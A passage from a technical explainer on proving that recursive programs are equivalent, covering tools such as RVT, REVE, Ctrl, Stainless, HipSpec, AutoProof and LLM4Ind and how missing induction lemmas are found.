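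The rule proves only partial equivalence, because its induction covers only runs that finish. For example, it accepts f(x) = 0 · f(x) and g(x) = 0 as partially equivalent because 0 · U(x) is 0 for every U. But f never returns, while g always does. Termination needs a separate proof, as in the previous section.

The rule also needs the two functions' recursive calls to have matching arguments. Consider two functions that add up the numbers from 1 to n. Both return n if n ≤ 1. Otherwise, plainSum(n) returns n + plainSum(n − 1), and pairSum(n) returns n + (n − 1) + pairSum(n − 2). For n = 3, replacing the recursive calls with U gives 3 + U(2) and 3 + 2 + U(1). The solver has no constraint relating U(2) to U(1). If both were 0, the results would be 3 and 5, so the proof fails even though the functions are equal.

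Different base cases can also make the proof fail. If one factorial function stops at n = 1 and another at n = 0, then for n = 1 the first returns 1 and the second returns 1 · U(0), where U(0) could be anything.

#### Unrolling the calls until they line up

We can repair the first mismatch by *unrolling* `plainSum`, which means replacing its recursive call with the function's body. For n ≥ 3 it then returns n + (n − 1) + plainSum(n − 2), like `pairSum`, and the rule applies. But unrolling also creates a new mismatch at n = 2, where the unrolled `plainSum` reaches its base case and returns 2 + 1, while `pairSum` returns 2 + 1 + U(0).

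Veitsman therefore splits the inputs into two groups. The first contains every input on which at least one program reaches a base case, here n ≤ 2. For these inputs, the tool keeps the real recursive calls and unrolls them until none is left, which normally takes only a few steps. The second group contains all other inputs, for which the tool uses U as before. Together the groups cover every input, so proving both parts proves partial equivalence. The factorial functions need the same split but no unrolling beforehand.

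In Veitsman's version, the user specifies how often to unroll each program, and each function may contain only one recursive call. Sayedoff and Strichman removed both restrictions. Their main example is a pair of Fibonacci functions, the usual f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2) and g(n) = g(n − 2) + g(n − 2) + g(n − 3). Unrolling f(n − 1) once leaves both programs with calls on n − 2 and n − 3 only.

RVT finds this unrolling by generating a program that leaves open whether to unroll each call. It then runs a model checker to try to prove that the remaining calls of f and g never have the same set of arguments. If the model checker finds a counterexample, it contains the unrolling choices that make the two sets of arguments the same.

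Some equivalent programs have no such unrolling. Sayedoff and Strichman give the example of two functions that sum an array, one from the front and the other from the back. Even when an unrolling exists, the base cases may be a problem. In their Pascal's triangle example, some inputs make one recursive call stop immediately while another continues for a number of steps that grows with the input. The calls for such inputs can't be unrolled completely, and the tool times out.

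An uninterpreted function can also leave out useful facts about results. Veitsman describes two functions that return 1 for n ≤ 0 and otherwise inspect the result of their recursive call. If that result is negative, one returns 2 and the other returns 4. If not, both return 5. The functions never return a negative number, so they are equal, but the solver can choose a negative value for U. To prevent this, Veitsman computes the range of possible results beforehand and restricts U to it.

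### Coupling predicates

Two programs can correspond throughout their execution even if their variables are never equal. A *coupling predicate* is a formula that relates the variables of one program to those of the other at matching points in their execution. The tool REVE searches for such formulas automatically. *Relational Program Reasoning Using Compiler IR*, by Kiefer, Klebanov and Ulbrich, describes a version that works on C code after a compiler has reduced it to simple jumps and function calls.

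Their main example compares the dietlibc and OpenBSD implementations of `memchr`, a C library function that searches the first n bytes of a memory area for a given value c. Both use a loop with a counter for the remaining bytes and a pointer to the current position, but they decrease the counter at different points. When searching 100 bytes, the dietlibc counter is 99 the first time through the loop body and 98 the second, while the OpenBSD counter is 100 and then 99. This suggests the coupling predicate that the OpenBSD counter is always one higher than the dietlibc counter, while the pointers, c and the memory are the same in both.

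The proof is again an induction. The predicate holds when both programs first enter the loop. If it holds at the start of one round, it holds at the start of the next, because both counters fall by 1 and both pointers advance by 1. The dietlibc loop continues if its counter is not 0, and the OpenBSD loop continues if its counter is not 1. Under the predicate, these conditions are equivalent, so the loops also stop together.

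REVE has to find the predicate as well as check it. The user marks matching points in the two programs, with at least one in every loop. For each loop-free stretch between these points, REVE generates an implication: if the still unknown predicate holds at the start and both programs execute the stretch, it holds at the end. These implications are called *Horn clauses*, and a solver can search for formulas that make all of them true. If it finds suitable formulas, the programs are equivalent, provided that both terminate. For loops that run a different number of times, REVE can add implications in which one program runs another iteration while the other waits.

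REVE treats a pair of recursive calls similarly, with an unknown relation over the arguments and results of both calls. Godlin and Strichman's hypothesis, that equal arguments give equal results, is one possible relation. REVE can also find others, such as one result being larger than the other by the value of an accumulator.

Kiefer and colleagues tested 18 pairs of C library functions. With one of the two solvers they used, REVE proved all 18 equivalent, the slowest in 48 seconds. It also found a counterexample for an early version of dietlibc's `memchr`, which returned a position one too high.

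The proof for the two current versions of `memchr` is about idealised integers, but the real functions differ from each other. The OpenBSD version converts c to a byte before comparing, and the dietlibc version doesn't. If c is 321, the OpenBSD version searches for the byte 65, while the dietlibc version finds nothing because no byte equals 321. Kiefer and colleagues say that their tool treats integers as unbounded, which probably explains why it did not detect this difference.

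### Rewriting induction

Fuhs and colleagues translate both programs into rewrite rules, as the previous section described, and prove equations between them with a method called *rewriting induction*. The user doesn't pick a variable or a function to induct on. Instead, the prover keeps a list of equations it still has to prove and a list of rules it may use as induction hypotheses. They demonstrate the method on two factorial functions:

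```
factR(n):
    if n <= 1:  return 1
    otherwise:  return n * factR(n - 1)

factI(n):  return iter(n, 1, 1)

iter(n, x, i):
    if i > n:   return x
    otherwise:  return iter(n, x * i, i + 1)
```

The goal is to prove factR(n) = factI(n) for n ≥ 1. *Simplification* evaluates one side of the equation for one or more steps. Here it changes factI(n) to iter(n, 1, 1) and then to iter(n, 1, 2), so the goal becomes factR(n) = iter(n, 1, 2).

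*Expansion* splits an equation into one case for each rule that could apply to a chosen function call. Expanding factR(n) gives two cases. Expansion also saves the equation as a new rule, the induction hypothesis, which lets the prover replace factR(n) with iter(n, 1, 2) from then on.

For n = 1, both sides simplify to 1, and *deletion* removes the equation from the list. For n > 1, the left side is n · factR(n − 1). The new rule turns this into n · iter(n − 1, 1, 2), and the right side simplifies to iter(n, 2, 3). So the prover still has to show that n · iter(n − 1, 1, 2) = iter(n, 2, 3).

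The prover can use the hypothesis only after at least one real step of the program, so the hypothesis isn't circular. The prover must also show that the program's rules and the new rule together cannot run forever. Since the method requires termination from the start, a completed proof establishes total equivalence.

In this example, repeating the same steps doesn't finish the proof. The next equations are n · iter(n − 1, 2, 3) = iter(n, 6, 4) and n · iter(n − 1, 6, 4) = iter(n, 24, 5), and the earlier hypotheses never match the later equations. The tool Ctrl detects the lack of progress and replaces the changing numbers with variables. This gives a more general equation, which Ctrl can prove.

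Rewriting induction can also refute a claim. For example, the claim factI(n) = factR(n − 1) leads to 2 = 1 when n = 2. But once the prover has added a guessed equation, a contradiction may only mean that the guess was wrong, so Ctrl tracks whether a contradiction would still refute the original claim.

The two programs don't need to make matching calls. Ctrl proves that two functions for adding up the numbers to n are equal although one stops at 0 and the other at 1, a case Godlin and Strichman had said their original rule could not handle. It also proves that a loop adding up an array from the front computes the same sum as a recursive function that starts from the back, even though no unrolling can make their calls match.

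Ctrl's success depends largely on whether it generalises correctly. Fuhs and colleagues compared 15 student programs that sum the numbers up to n with a recursive reference, and Ctrl proved 9 of them correct. Of 25 comparisons from the research literature, it proved 4, disproved 3 and left 18 undecided.

### How the tools compare on 17 pairs

Milovančević and Kunčak compared their system with REVE and RVT on 17 pairs of equivalent recursive programs, taken from papers about the other two tools. The comparison did not include Ctrl. The table shows how many pairs each tool proved equivalent.

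| Where the pairs come from | Pairs | Stainless | REVE | RVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE's collection of recursive programs | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| RVT paper of 2022 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| RVT paper of 2016 (factorials) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **14** | **8** | **8** |

REVE did well on its own collection and badly elsewhere. Milovančević and Kunčak point out that it matches loops and function calls in the order they occur. For the Fibonacci pair f and g, this would match f(n − 1) with g(n − 2), and the solver would have to find a useful relation between two different Fibonacci numbers.

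RVT failed on the Pascal's triangle pair and on two of the four Fibonacci pairs. Sayedoff and Strichman had presented all three as examples their method cannot handle. In one Fibonacci pair, every function takes an extra true-or-false argument and reverses it at each call. The argument doesn't affect the first function's result, but after unrolling it has different values in the two programs. U may therefore return different results, so the proof fails. In the other pair, one function makes three recursive calls but uses only two of the results if n is odd. The unused call has no matching call in the other program.

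Stainless proved all of these, and the pair f and g shows why it depends less on matching calls. With f as the template, unfolding f(n) gives f(n − 1) + f(n − 2), and unfolding f(n − 1) then gives f(n − 2) + f(n − 3) + f(n − 2). Every unfolded call comes with its own hypothesis, so the solver may replace f with g in each term. The result is g(n − 2) + g(n − 3) + g(n − 2), which is the definition of g(n) in a different order, so the proof succeeds without anyone having to find an unrolling that suits both programs.

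Two of Stainless's three failures were the termination failures on Ackermann and McCarthy 91 described in the previous section. Only Stainless has to prove termination, so the tools' totals count proofs of different things. The third failure was on a pair called "triangular", whose helper functions take different numbers of arguments. REVE proved this pair, presumably because a coupling predicate can relate an accumulator in one program to a result in the other.

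The totals are a rough guide at best, because they cover only 17 short pairs, several of which are variations on Fibonacci or factorial. The developers of one tool ran the comparison, although they chose pairs from their competitors' papers and, for REVE, tried every available solver and counted the best result. They ran RVT with its default settings, but Veitsman's technique needs the user to specify the unrolling, so RVT might have proved more of the factorial pairs if they had done that.

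### Which method to try

If the candidate is a light revision of the reference, Godlin and Strichman's rule is a good first choice. The recursive calls in the two programs probably still correspond, and the remaining proof contains no recursion. Unlike Stainless and Ctrl, the rule also works when nobody can prove that the reference terminates.

A function that an AI system writes from a description need not make the same recursive calls as the reference. For such candidates on lists and trees, it is better to start with functional induction, using each program in turn as the template. Functional induction also gives counterexamples, which are useful because many candidates will be wrong. Someone writing the proof in a proof assistant can use structural induction if both functions call themselves only on the tail of a list or the branches of a tree. If one of them makes any other kind of recursive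 call, functional induction on that function avoids the need to invent a suitable induction hypothesis.

For C code that moves through memory with loops, coupling predicates have worked best so far, provided the two loops do roughly the same work in each iteration. Whether integer sizes and conversions matter needs a separate check. Rewriting induction is worth trying when a loop has to match a recursive reference over numbers or arrays, because Fuhs and colleagues designed Ctrl's generalisation for this case.

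Running several tools on the same pair is reasonable, because one tool's failure is only weak evidence that another will fail. Each of the 17 pairs was proved by at least one of the three tools, but no tool proved all 17.

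## Finding the lemma when the induction gets stuck

An induction can fail even though the two programs are equal, usually because the induction hypothesis is too weak or is about terms that never appear in the goal. In such cases, including the running example, someone has to find a *lemma* (an auxiliary statement with its own proof) or a stronger version of the claim.

### The accumulator proof

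We want to prove sumA(l, 0) = sumR(l) for every list l, by structural induction on l. If l is empty, both sides are 0. Otherwise, let h be the head of l and t its tail. The induction hypothesis is sumA(t, 0) = sumR(t). Unfolding both programs once leaves this goal:

```
sumA(t, h) = h + sumR(t)
```

The hypothesis is about sumA(t, 0), but the goal contains sumA(t, h), so we can't use the hypothesis to rewrite the left side. Unfolding `sumA` again makes the mismatch worse, because if t starts with k, the running total becomes h + k, and each further step adds another term.

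The remedy is *generalisation*, which means proving a stronger statement because its induction hypothesis is strong enough to use. Here we replace the 0 with a variable and claim that sumA(l, a) = a + sumR(l) for every list l and every number a. The induction now has these two cases:

- **The list is empty.** `sumA` returns a, and the right side is a + 0, which is also a.
- **The list has head h and tail t.** The hypothesis is that sumA(t, b) = b + sumR(t) for every number b. By definition, sumA(l, a) is sumA(t, a + h). Taking a + h for b, the hypothesis turns this into (a + h) + sumR(t). The right side, a + sumR(l), unfolds to a + (h + sumR(t)). The two are equal because addition is associative.

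Setting a to 0 gives sumA(l, 0) = 0 + sumR(l) = sumR(l), the original claim.

A stronger claim can be easier to prove by induction because we also get to assume the stronger claim for the tail. That assumption has to hold for every value of the accumulator. If we fixed a before starting the induction, the hypothesis would be about sumA(t, a) and the goal about sumA(t, a + h), and we would be stuck again. In Lean, adding `generalizing a` to the induction command avoids this.

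Apart from a + 0 = a and 0 + x = x, the proof uses only the associativity of addition. The associativity step fails for floating-point numbers, as it should, because the two programs can return different results on them.

If the candidate computed h + a instead of a + h, the last step would also need addition to be commutative. Addition of numbers is, but if we used the same two programs to join strings, the candidate would join them in reverse order. So when a proof gets stuck on an algebraic law that looks obvious, it is worth checking that the law holds for the data in question.

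The list-reversing function that Boyer and Moore's prover failed on has the same structure. In *Automating Inductive Proofs using Theory Exploration*, Claessen, Johansson and colleagues call it `revacc(xs, ys)`, where `ys` is the accumulator, and compare it with a plain reversal function, `rev`. Induction gets stuck on `revacc(xs, []) = rev(xs)` but succeeds on `revacc(xs, ys) = rev(xs) ++ ys`, where `++` joins two lists. The proof again relies on associativity, this time of `++`.

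### When neither side of the hypothesis appears

Replacing a constant with a variable is not always enough. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Functional Program Equivalence via Directed Lemma Synthesis*, start from the claim that reversing a list and sorting it leave the same sum:

```
sum(rev(xs)) = sum(sort(xs))

rev(l):
    if l is empty:  return l
    otherwise:      return snoc(head(l), rev(tail(l)))

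sort(l):
    if l is empty:  return l
    otherwise:      return ins(head(l), sort(tail(l)))
```

Here `sum` is the same function as `sumR`, snoc(x, l) puts x at the end of l, and ins(x, l) inserts x into l in front of the first element that is at least as large. For a list with head h and tail t, the hypothesis is sum(rev(t)) = sum(sort(t)), and the goal unfolds to this:

```
sum(snoc(h, rev(t))) = sum(ins(h, sort(t)))
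```

Neither side of the hypothesis appears in the goal, because `snoc` and `ins` come between `sum` and the lists rev(t) and sort(t). We can't unfold `snoc` further until we know whether rev(t) is empty, and we can't unfold `ins` further until we know whether sort(t) is empty.

The lemma sum(rev(xs)) = sum(xs) reduces the original claim to sum(xs) = sum(sort(xs)), and ordinary induction works on both. For the lemma, the goal unfolds to sum(snoc(h, rev(t))) = h + sum(t). This time the right side contains sum(t), and the induction hypothesis lets us replace it with sum(rev(t)). Since rev(t) now appears on both sides, we can replace it with an arbitrary list r, which leaves sum(snoc(h, r)) = h + sum(r). We prove this by a second induction, on r. If r starts with x and the rest of r sums to s, the two sides are x + (h + s) and h + (x + s), which are equal. The proof about `sort` is similar and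 ends with sum(ins(h, r)) = h + sum(r) for any list r.

Sun and colleagues also prove that the original induction could not have worked, however a prover rearranged the goal. They construct a mathematical structure in which all the definitions hold, but which contains some infinite "lists" besides the ordinary ones. The claim is true of one that consists of zeros, since its sum is 0 whether it is reversed or sorted. With −1 added to the front, the sum is 0 when the list is reversed and −1 when it is sorted. The claim is then true of the tail but false of the whole list, so the induction step does not follow from the definitions and the induction hypothesis alone.

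### Why the goal does not contain the lemma

Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut*. In first-order logic without induction, cuts can shorten proofs but are never necessary. Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem shows how to convert any proof with cuts into one without them. Every formula in the converted proof is an instance of some part of the goal or of the axioms, so a prover never has to invent a formula.

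With an induction rule, this no longer works. Hetzl and Wong (2017), in *Some observations on the logical foundations of inductive theorem proving*, prove this using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem implies that a version of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it allows induction only on formulas with up to k alternating layers of "there exists" and "for all". Arithmetic with unrestricted induction can prove that version consistent, so the proof must use induction on a formula with more than k layers. The consistency statement has only one layer, a "for all", so no part of it can supply such a formula. The argument works for every k, so the formula a proof needs may be arbitrarily more complicated than the goal.

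Consistency statements are unlike everyday code, but the running example also needs an invented formula. The generalised claim must include the variable a and an addition, neither of which appears in the original claim, sumA(l, 0) = sumR(l).

The difficulty arises only because the proof has to cover inputs of every size. *CERES for First-Order Schemata* (2013) gives a small example in which applying a function f preserves a property. For any fixed n, we can prove without induction that applying f n times preserves the property, by using the assumption n times. Proving it for all n requires an inductive lemma that cannot be eliminated. Similarly, we can check `sumA` against `sumR` on all three-element lists without induction, by unfolding both programs.

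Whether cut elimination strictly fails depends on how the logic is set up. *A Sequent Calculus for Non-Monotone Inductive Definitions* (2026) notes that Brotherston and Simpson proved cut elimination for one system with induction. A prover for that system could do without separate lemmas, but it would still have to invent induction hypotheses that appear nowhere in the goal. Cut elimination fails in cyclic proofs, which replace explicit induction with goals that recur. The counterexample in *The failure of cut-elimination in cyclic proof for first-order logic* (2021) relates two recursive definitions of addition.

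An experiment by Hetzl and Wong suggests that inventing the induction formulas is most of the work. They took 53 hand-written proofs of standard benchmark problems and gave a fairly simple first-order prover only the induction formulas from each. The prover completed 48 of the proofs within a minute each, taking 3.3 seconds on average.

### What one family of provers cannot prove

When a prover fails to find a proof, we normally can't tell whether it needed more time or could never have found one. Stefan Hetzl and Jannik Vierling worked out what one family of provers cannot prove: saturation provers that handle induction by looking for a cycle among the consequences of the negated claim.

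Suppose the claim fails for some number n. The prover looks for a set of statements S(n) that follows from this assumption, where S(0) is contradictory and S(n + 1) implies S(n). If S(n) held for any number, it would also hold for every smaller number down to 0, which is impossible. The claim therefore holds for every n. Hetzl and Vierling call such a set a *clause set cycle*. The best-known method of this kind is the n-clause calculus of Kersani and Peltier.

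Hetzl and Vierling (2019) proved in *Clause Set Cycles and Induction* that anything these provers can prove also follows by ordinary induction on formulas whose only quantifiers are "there exists" at the front. The provers therefore cannot prove claims that need induction on more complicated formulas.

But some very simple claims are out of reach as well. Hetzl and Vierling (2021), in *Unprovability results for clause set cycles*, consider these two statements about natural numbers, where addition is defined by x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1:

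- If x + 0 = y + x, then y = 0.
- If x + 0 = x + x, then x = 0.

The second is the first with y set to x. Yet provers in this family can prove the first but not the second, even if the user supplies the commutative and associative laws as axioms.

By hand, the induction works for the first statement but gets stuck on the second. For the first, the step from x to x + 1 starts from x + 1 = y + (x + 1). Removing 1 from each side leaves x = y + x, and the hypothesis gives y = 0. For the second, the step starts from x + 1 = (x + 1) + (x + 1), and removing 1 from each side leaves x = (x + 1) + x. The hypothesis doesn't apply because it is about x = x + x. As with `sumA`, the proof works only if one quantity can stay fixed while the other changes. Hetzl and Vierling conjecture that these provers fail because their induction formulas cannot contain a second variable for this purpose.

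The induction also yields facts only about n itself. Suppose we know that a property holds for 0 and holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x. Induction shows that every number has the property, including f(n) for any function f. These provers can derive the property for n but not for f(n).

Running the prover longer never helps with such claims, but stating a more general claim can. The family can prove that every number is even or odd, which induction on quantifier-free formulas cannot do when the only operations are addition, successor and predecessor. The results don't cover provers that introduce new symbols during the search.

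### Learning from the failed attempt

The oldest way to find a lemma is to look at where the proof got stuck. *Rippling*, a technique for guiding the induction step, makes this systematic. It marks where the goal differs from the hypothesis and allows only rewrites that move those differences out of the way, until the rest of the goal matches the hypothesis. In the earlier proof about joining three lists, the difference was the element x in front of t, and unfolding `append` moved it to the front of both sides.

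When no rule can move a difference any further, the kind of failure suggests a repair. Ireland and Bundy (1996), in *Productive use of failure in inductive proof*, built a prover that uses failed rippling to find missing lemmas and generalisations. For `sumA`, the difference is the h in the accumulator, where the hypothesis has a fixed 0, which suggests replacing the 0 with a variable.

*A Divergence Critic* describes a program that looks for something that keeps accumulating in a proof that never finishes, then proposes a lemma to move it out of the way. In the sumA example, the running total accumulates, and a suitable lemma would be sumA(t, a + h) = h + sumA(t, a). With a = 0, the lemma turns sumA(t, h) into h + sumA(t, 0), so the original hypothesis applies.

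A simpler repair, used by provers such as ACL2 and Zeno, is to replace an expression that appears on both sides with a variable. This is how rev(t) became r in the `rev` proof. According to Claessen and colleagues, the technique works very well for many proofs but not for the accumulator version of `rev`. The older prover CLAM could find the generalisation needed there, but only if the user first supplied some basic lemmas.

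### Enumerating lemmas by testing

Theory exploration collects facts about a program's functions before a proof gets stuck, since some of them may be the missing lemmas. Claessen and colleagues built HipSpec, which does this for Haskell programs.

HipSpec's QuickSpec component first builds thousands of expressions from the program's functions and a few variables, evaluates them on random inputs, typically 100, and groups those that always agree. Any two expressions in a group form a conjecture that they are equal. HipSpec then takes the conjectures roughly from simplest to most complicated, skips those that follow from lemmas it already has, and tries to prove the rest by induction. Each proved conjecture becomes a lemma for later attempts, and HipSpec retries the failed ones when it has proved new lemmas.

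HipSpec proved seven lemmas for the two ways of reversing a list. One, revacc(xs, rev(ys)) = rev(ys ++ xs), implies the original claim when ys is empty. It differs from the generalisation a person would write down but serves the same purpose.

HipSpec also proved that rotating a list by its own length gives back the same list, where one rotation moves the first element to the end. Researchers had listed this in 2005 as a challenge that no automatic system could meet. The direct induction fails, but HipSpec found that rotating xs ++ ys by the length of xs gives ys ++ xs, which can be proved by induction. The whole process took 17 seconds.

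Johansson and Smallbone (2021), in *Conjectures, Tests and Proofs*, measured how much such lemmas help an existing prover. Vampire alone proved 7 of 50 benchmark theorems that often need lemmas. When they used a 90-line script to give it QuickSpec's conjectures first and let it use any it could prove, the total rose to 25. HipSpec had proved 44 of the same theorems. For Isabelle users, *Hipster* (2014) offers the same kind of search and can suggest lemmas when a proof is stuck.

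The number of expressions grows very quickly, and Johansson and Smallbone say the search becomes intractable with about 30 functions or expressions of more than about nine symbols. Testing also slows down when a function such as exponentiation produces huge values.

HipSpec is also limited to conjecturing equations. It could not prove that insertion sort returns a sorted list, because the proof needs the lemma that `ins` keeps a list sorted *if* the list was sorted before. The lemma is false without that condition. QuickSpec can now find conditional facts, but the user has to specify which conditions to consider.

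Much of what the search finds is also irrelevant. For the claim about sum(rev(xs)) and sum(sort(xs)), Sun and colleagues report that HipSpec finds rev(rev(xs)) = xs, which is true but of little help.

### Constructing the lemma that the proof needs

Sun and colleagues' own tool, AutoProof, is based on the observation that some equations, which they call *induction-friendly*, guarantee that the induction hypothesis will be usable. In the simplest case, one side is a single call to a function that recurses on the tail, such as `sum(xs)`. Unfolding `sum(xs)` always produces `sum(t)`, where `t` is the tail, and `sum(t)` is one side of the hypothesis. The equation `sum(rev(xs)) = sum(sort(xs))` is not induction-friendly, because both sides apply `sum` to the result of another function.

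AutoProof therefore looks for a single recursive function f that computes the same as one of the two sides, say sum(rev(xs)). It knows that f must have this form:

```
f(l):
    if l is empty:  return base
    otherwise:      return comb(head(l), f(tail(l)))
```

Only `base` and `comb` are missing, and AutoProof finds them with a program synthesiser, a tool that searches for code with a required behaviour. The two searches are separate and small. Here the synthesiser finds that `base` is 0 and `comb` adds its two arguments, so f is `sum`. This gives the lemma the proof needs, sum(rev(xs)) = sum(xs). AutoProof then has to prove sum(rev(xs)) = f(xs) and f(xs) = sum(sort(xs)), which are both induction-friendly.

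A second technique deals with functions that recurse on different arguments. If one side of an equation adds two numbers by recursion on the first and the other side by recursion on the second, AutoProof looks for a function that computes the same sum but recurses on the other argument. Sun and colleagues prove that if the synthesiser finds every function AutoProof requests, the two techniques eventually turn any goal into induction-friendly goals.

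CVC4Ind is an SMT solver that supports induction and finds its lemmas by enumeration. AutoProof uses the same solver with the enumeration switched off. With six minutes per task, AutoProof solved 161 of 270 tasks and CVC4Ind solved 123. AutoProof took an average of 3.64 seconds per solved task, compared with 80.36 seconds for CVC4Ind.

AutoProof's gain over CVC4Ind on established problems is smaller than the total suggests. The paper added 22 tasks of its own that mix lists with built-in integers, and AutoProof solved 21 of these while CVC4Ind solved 3. On the other 248 tasks, AutoProof solved 140 and CVC4Ind solved 120. The times are also hard to compare directly because the two tools did not solve the same tasks.

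AutoProof is less suited to accumulators because it accepts only functions whose other arguments stay the same in the recursive call, and `sumA` changes its second argument. Sun and colleagues show that any such function can be rewritten as a combination of functions that AutoProof accepts, but this makes the problem more complicated. They report that AutoProof fails mainly when a lemma itself needs a changing argument or when the synthesiser runs out of time.

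### Asking a language model for lemmas

A person who has seen many inductive proofs can often guess the missing lemma. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the same. Its tool, LLM4Ind, uses a model to suggest lemmas and a solver, normally the SMT solver cvc5, to do all the proving.

Feng and colleagues' main example is x · y = y · x for unary natural numbers, where multiplication is defined by recursion on the first factor. cvc5 can't prove this in 20 minutes. When they simply asked a model for helpful lemmas, some of its suggestions were false, such as x + 0 = 0, and others were true but did not help, such as the associativity of addition. Others would have completed the proof, but cvc5 could not prove them either.

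They therefore wrote two more specific prompts. The first tells the model to rewrite one side of the goal step by step, as a person would on paper, and to submit any step it can't justify as a conjecture. For x · y = y · x, the induction step goes like this:

```
(x + 1) · y  =  x · y + y      by definition
             =  y · x + y      by the induction hypothesis
             =  y · (x + 1)    no justification
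```

The last line becomes the conjecture y · x + y = y · (x + 1). This conjecture is enough to prove the goal, but cvc5 can't prove the conjecture alone, so LLM4Ind treats it as a new goal and prompts the model again. The unjustified step is now (y · x + x) + (y + 1) = (y · x + y) + (x + 1). In the second prompt, LLM4Ind instructs the model to simplify and generalise. The model replaces y · x with a variable t, which gives (t + x) + (y + 1) = (t + y) + (x + 1), and cvc5 proves this immediately.

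To save time, LLM4Ind discards a batch of suggested lemmas if any of them has a syntax error, merely repeats the goal, or can be shown within one second to contradict the definitions. Otherwise, it gives cvc5 one minute to prove the goal from the suggestions. It tries to prove the suggestions themselves only if cvc5 succeeds, requesting further lemmas where necessary, up to three levels deep.

Feng and colleagues tested LLM4Ind on 706 tasks from four existing benchmarks, allowing 20 minutes for each task. With an open-weight Qwen model, LLM4Ind solved 525 tasks, compared with 343 for Vampire and 293 for cvc5. The model calls for the whole run cost about $4. LLM4Ind was slower, averaging 97 seconds per solved task, compared with 19 for Vampire and 3 for cvc5. On one benchmark, Vampire solved 122 tasks and LLM4Ind solved 114, although LLM4Ind solved 129 when it used GPT-5.

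The prompts made a large difference. The Qwen model's total was 379 with a short, general request for lemmas. GPT-5's totals were higher, at 450 with the short request and 552 with the detailed prompts, so the prompts mattered less for the stronger model. All the models in the study date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

LLM4Ind solved 180 tasks on AutoProof's own benchmarks to AutoProof's 161, but Feng and colleagues took AutoProof's result from its paper instead of running the tool themselves. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the models may have seen many of the lemmas in training. The success rate could be lower for candidates that use unusual functions.

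### Why a wrong suggestion costs only time

The source of a lemma, whether a person, an enumeration or a language model, doesn't affect the soundness of a proof. The prover may use the lemma only once it has been proved, and a false lemma has no proof.

LLM4Ind follows this rule even though it uses suggestions before proving them, because it must later prove any suggestion it relies on. For example, the false suggestion x + 0 = 0 contradicts the definition of addition, and any goal follows from a contradiction, so the suggestion would pass the test for usefulness if the filter missed it. LLM4Ind would then have to prove it from the definitions, and would fail. AutoProof relies on the same protection when it accepts a synthesised function after testing it on random inputs. If the tests missed a mistake, the proof of the lemma fails.

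The proof of a lemma must not use the claim that the lemma is supposed to support, because the argument would then be circular. The protection against false lemmas is also lost if someone adds the lemma as an axiom or continues without finishing its proof. This matters just as much when an AI agent writes the complete proof, including its lemmas.

Wrong suggestions take time away from better ones. Feng and colleagues report that without the filter, bad conjectures sometimes used so much time that the task timed out. However, the filter raised the average number of solved tasks over three runs only from 514 to 521.

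A false lemma can also mislead the user into thinking that the two programs differ. A counterexample to the lemma shows only that the lemma is wrong, as with the equations that Ctrl guesses.

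## Proving code whose structure differs from the reference

In the examples so far, it was clear which candidate function corresponded to which reference function. Larger programs often put their recursion in helper functions. Someone who writes a candidate without seeing the reference will divide the work differently, choose other names and put the arguments in another order. A checker then has to work out which parts correspond before it can start an induction, and sometimes there are no corresponding parts.

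### Matching helper functions

Milovančević and Kunčak extended Stainless to search for corresponding helpers. Their example is an exercise on removing repeated elements from a list. This is the reference, where [x] is the list containing only x:

```
uniqR(l):  return unique(l, [])

unique(l, r):
    if l is empty:          return r
    if find(r, head(l)):    return unique(tail(l), r)
    otherwise:              return unique(tail(l), r ++ [head(l)])

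find(l, n):
    if l is empty:  return false
    otherwise:      return n = head(l) or find(tail(l), n)
```

A student wrote this candidate:

```
uniqA(l):  return distinct([], l)

distinct(a, b):
    if b is empty:          return a
    if isin(head(b), a):    return distinct(a, tail(b))
    otherwise:              return distinct(a ++ [head(b)], tail(b))

isin(n, l):
    if l is empty:  return false
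    otherwise:      return head(l) = n or isin(n, tail(l))
```

Neither `uniqR` nor `uniqA` calls itself, so functional induction has no recursion to follow, and the direct comparison times out. Stainless then looks for pairs of helpers that might be equivalent. Two helpers can match only if they have the same return type and the same argument types, in any order. `find` takes a list and a number and returns true or false, so its only possible match in the student's program is `isin`.

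`unique` and `distinct` both take two lists, so judging by types alone, `unique(l, r)` might equal either `distinct(l, r)` or `distinct(r, l)`. Stainless runs tests to choose between them. For example, with `l = [1, 1]` and `r` empty, `unique(l, r)` returns `[1]` but `distinct(l, r)` returns `[1, 1]`, which leaves only the swapped order. The tests only decide what Stainless tries to prove, so a wrong match that passes them can't lead to a false proof.

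The proof now has three parts:

- **find(l, n) = isin(n, l)**, by functional induction on `find`.
- **unique(l, r) = distinct(r, l)**, by functional induction on `unique`, after replacing the calls to `isin` with calls to `find`.
- **uniqR(l) = uniqA(l)**, which needs no induction once `distinct` has been replaced by `unique`.

`unique` and `distinct` both build their result in an accumulator, but this proof doesn't need a generalised claim because both functions add the same element at the same step, and functional induction gives the hypothesis for the changed accumulator.

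The student wrote `isin` with the library function `foldRight`, which amounts to the recursion shown above. The proof would fail if the student had used the similar function `foldLeft`, which starts at the front of the list and carries the answer in an accumulator, as `sumA` does. Milovančević and Kunčak report that their system would then need an extra lemma about associativity. Another common cause of failure is a helper function with no counterpart in the reference, such as one that reverses the list.

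RVT also matches helpers, by looking for functions with the same name. That works for two versions of one program but is much less useful when the programs have different authors.

### Going through an intermediate program

The first section mentioned `isSortedC`, a correct candidate that Stainless could not prove equal to the reference directly:

```
isSortedC(l):
    if l is empty:  return true
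    otherwise:      return chk(l, head(l), true)

chk(l, p, a):
    if l is empty:     return a
    if head(l) < p:    return false
    otherwise:         return chk(tail(l), head(l), a)
```

The recursion is in `chk`, which takes three arguments, while the reference's helper `loop` takes two. Stainless therefore can't match the helpers, and again neither main function calls itself.

`isSortedB` does call itself, so it can serve as the template. Suppose the list starts with x and y, where x ≤ y, and continues with r. `isSortedB` calls itself on the tail, and by the induction hypothesis the result is `isSortedC(tail)`, which unfolds to `chk(r, y, true)`. `isSortedC` applied to the whole list unfolds to the same call. The other cases are easy, so `isSortedC` equals `isSortedB`. Stainless has already proved that `isSortedB` equals the reference, so `isSortedC` does too.

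An intermediate program can even remove the need for a generalised claim. Consider this reference for finding the largest element of a list, and a candidate with an accumulator:

```
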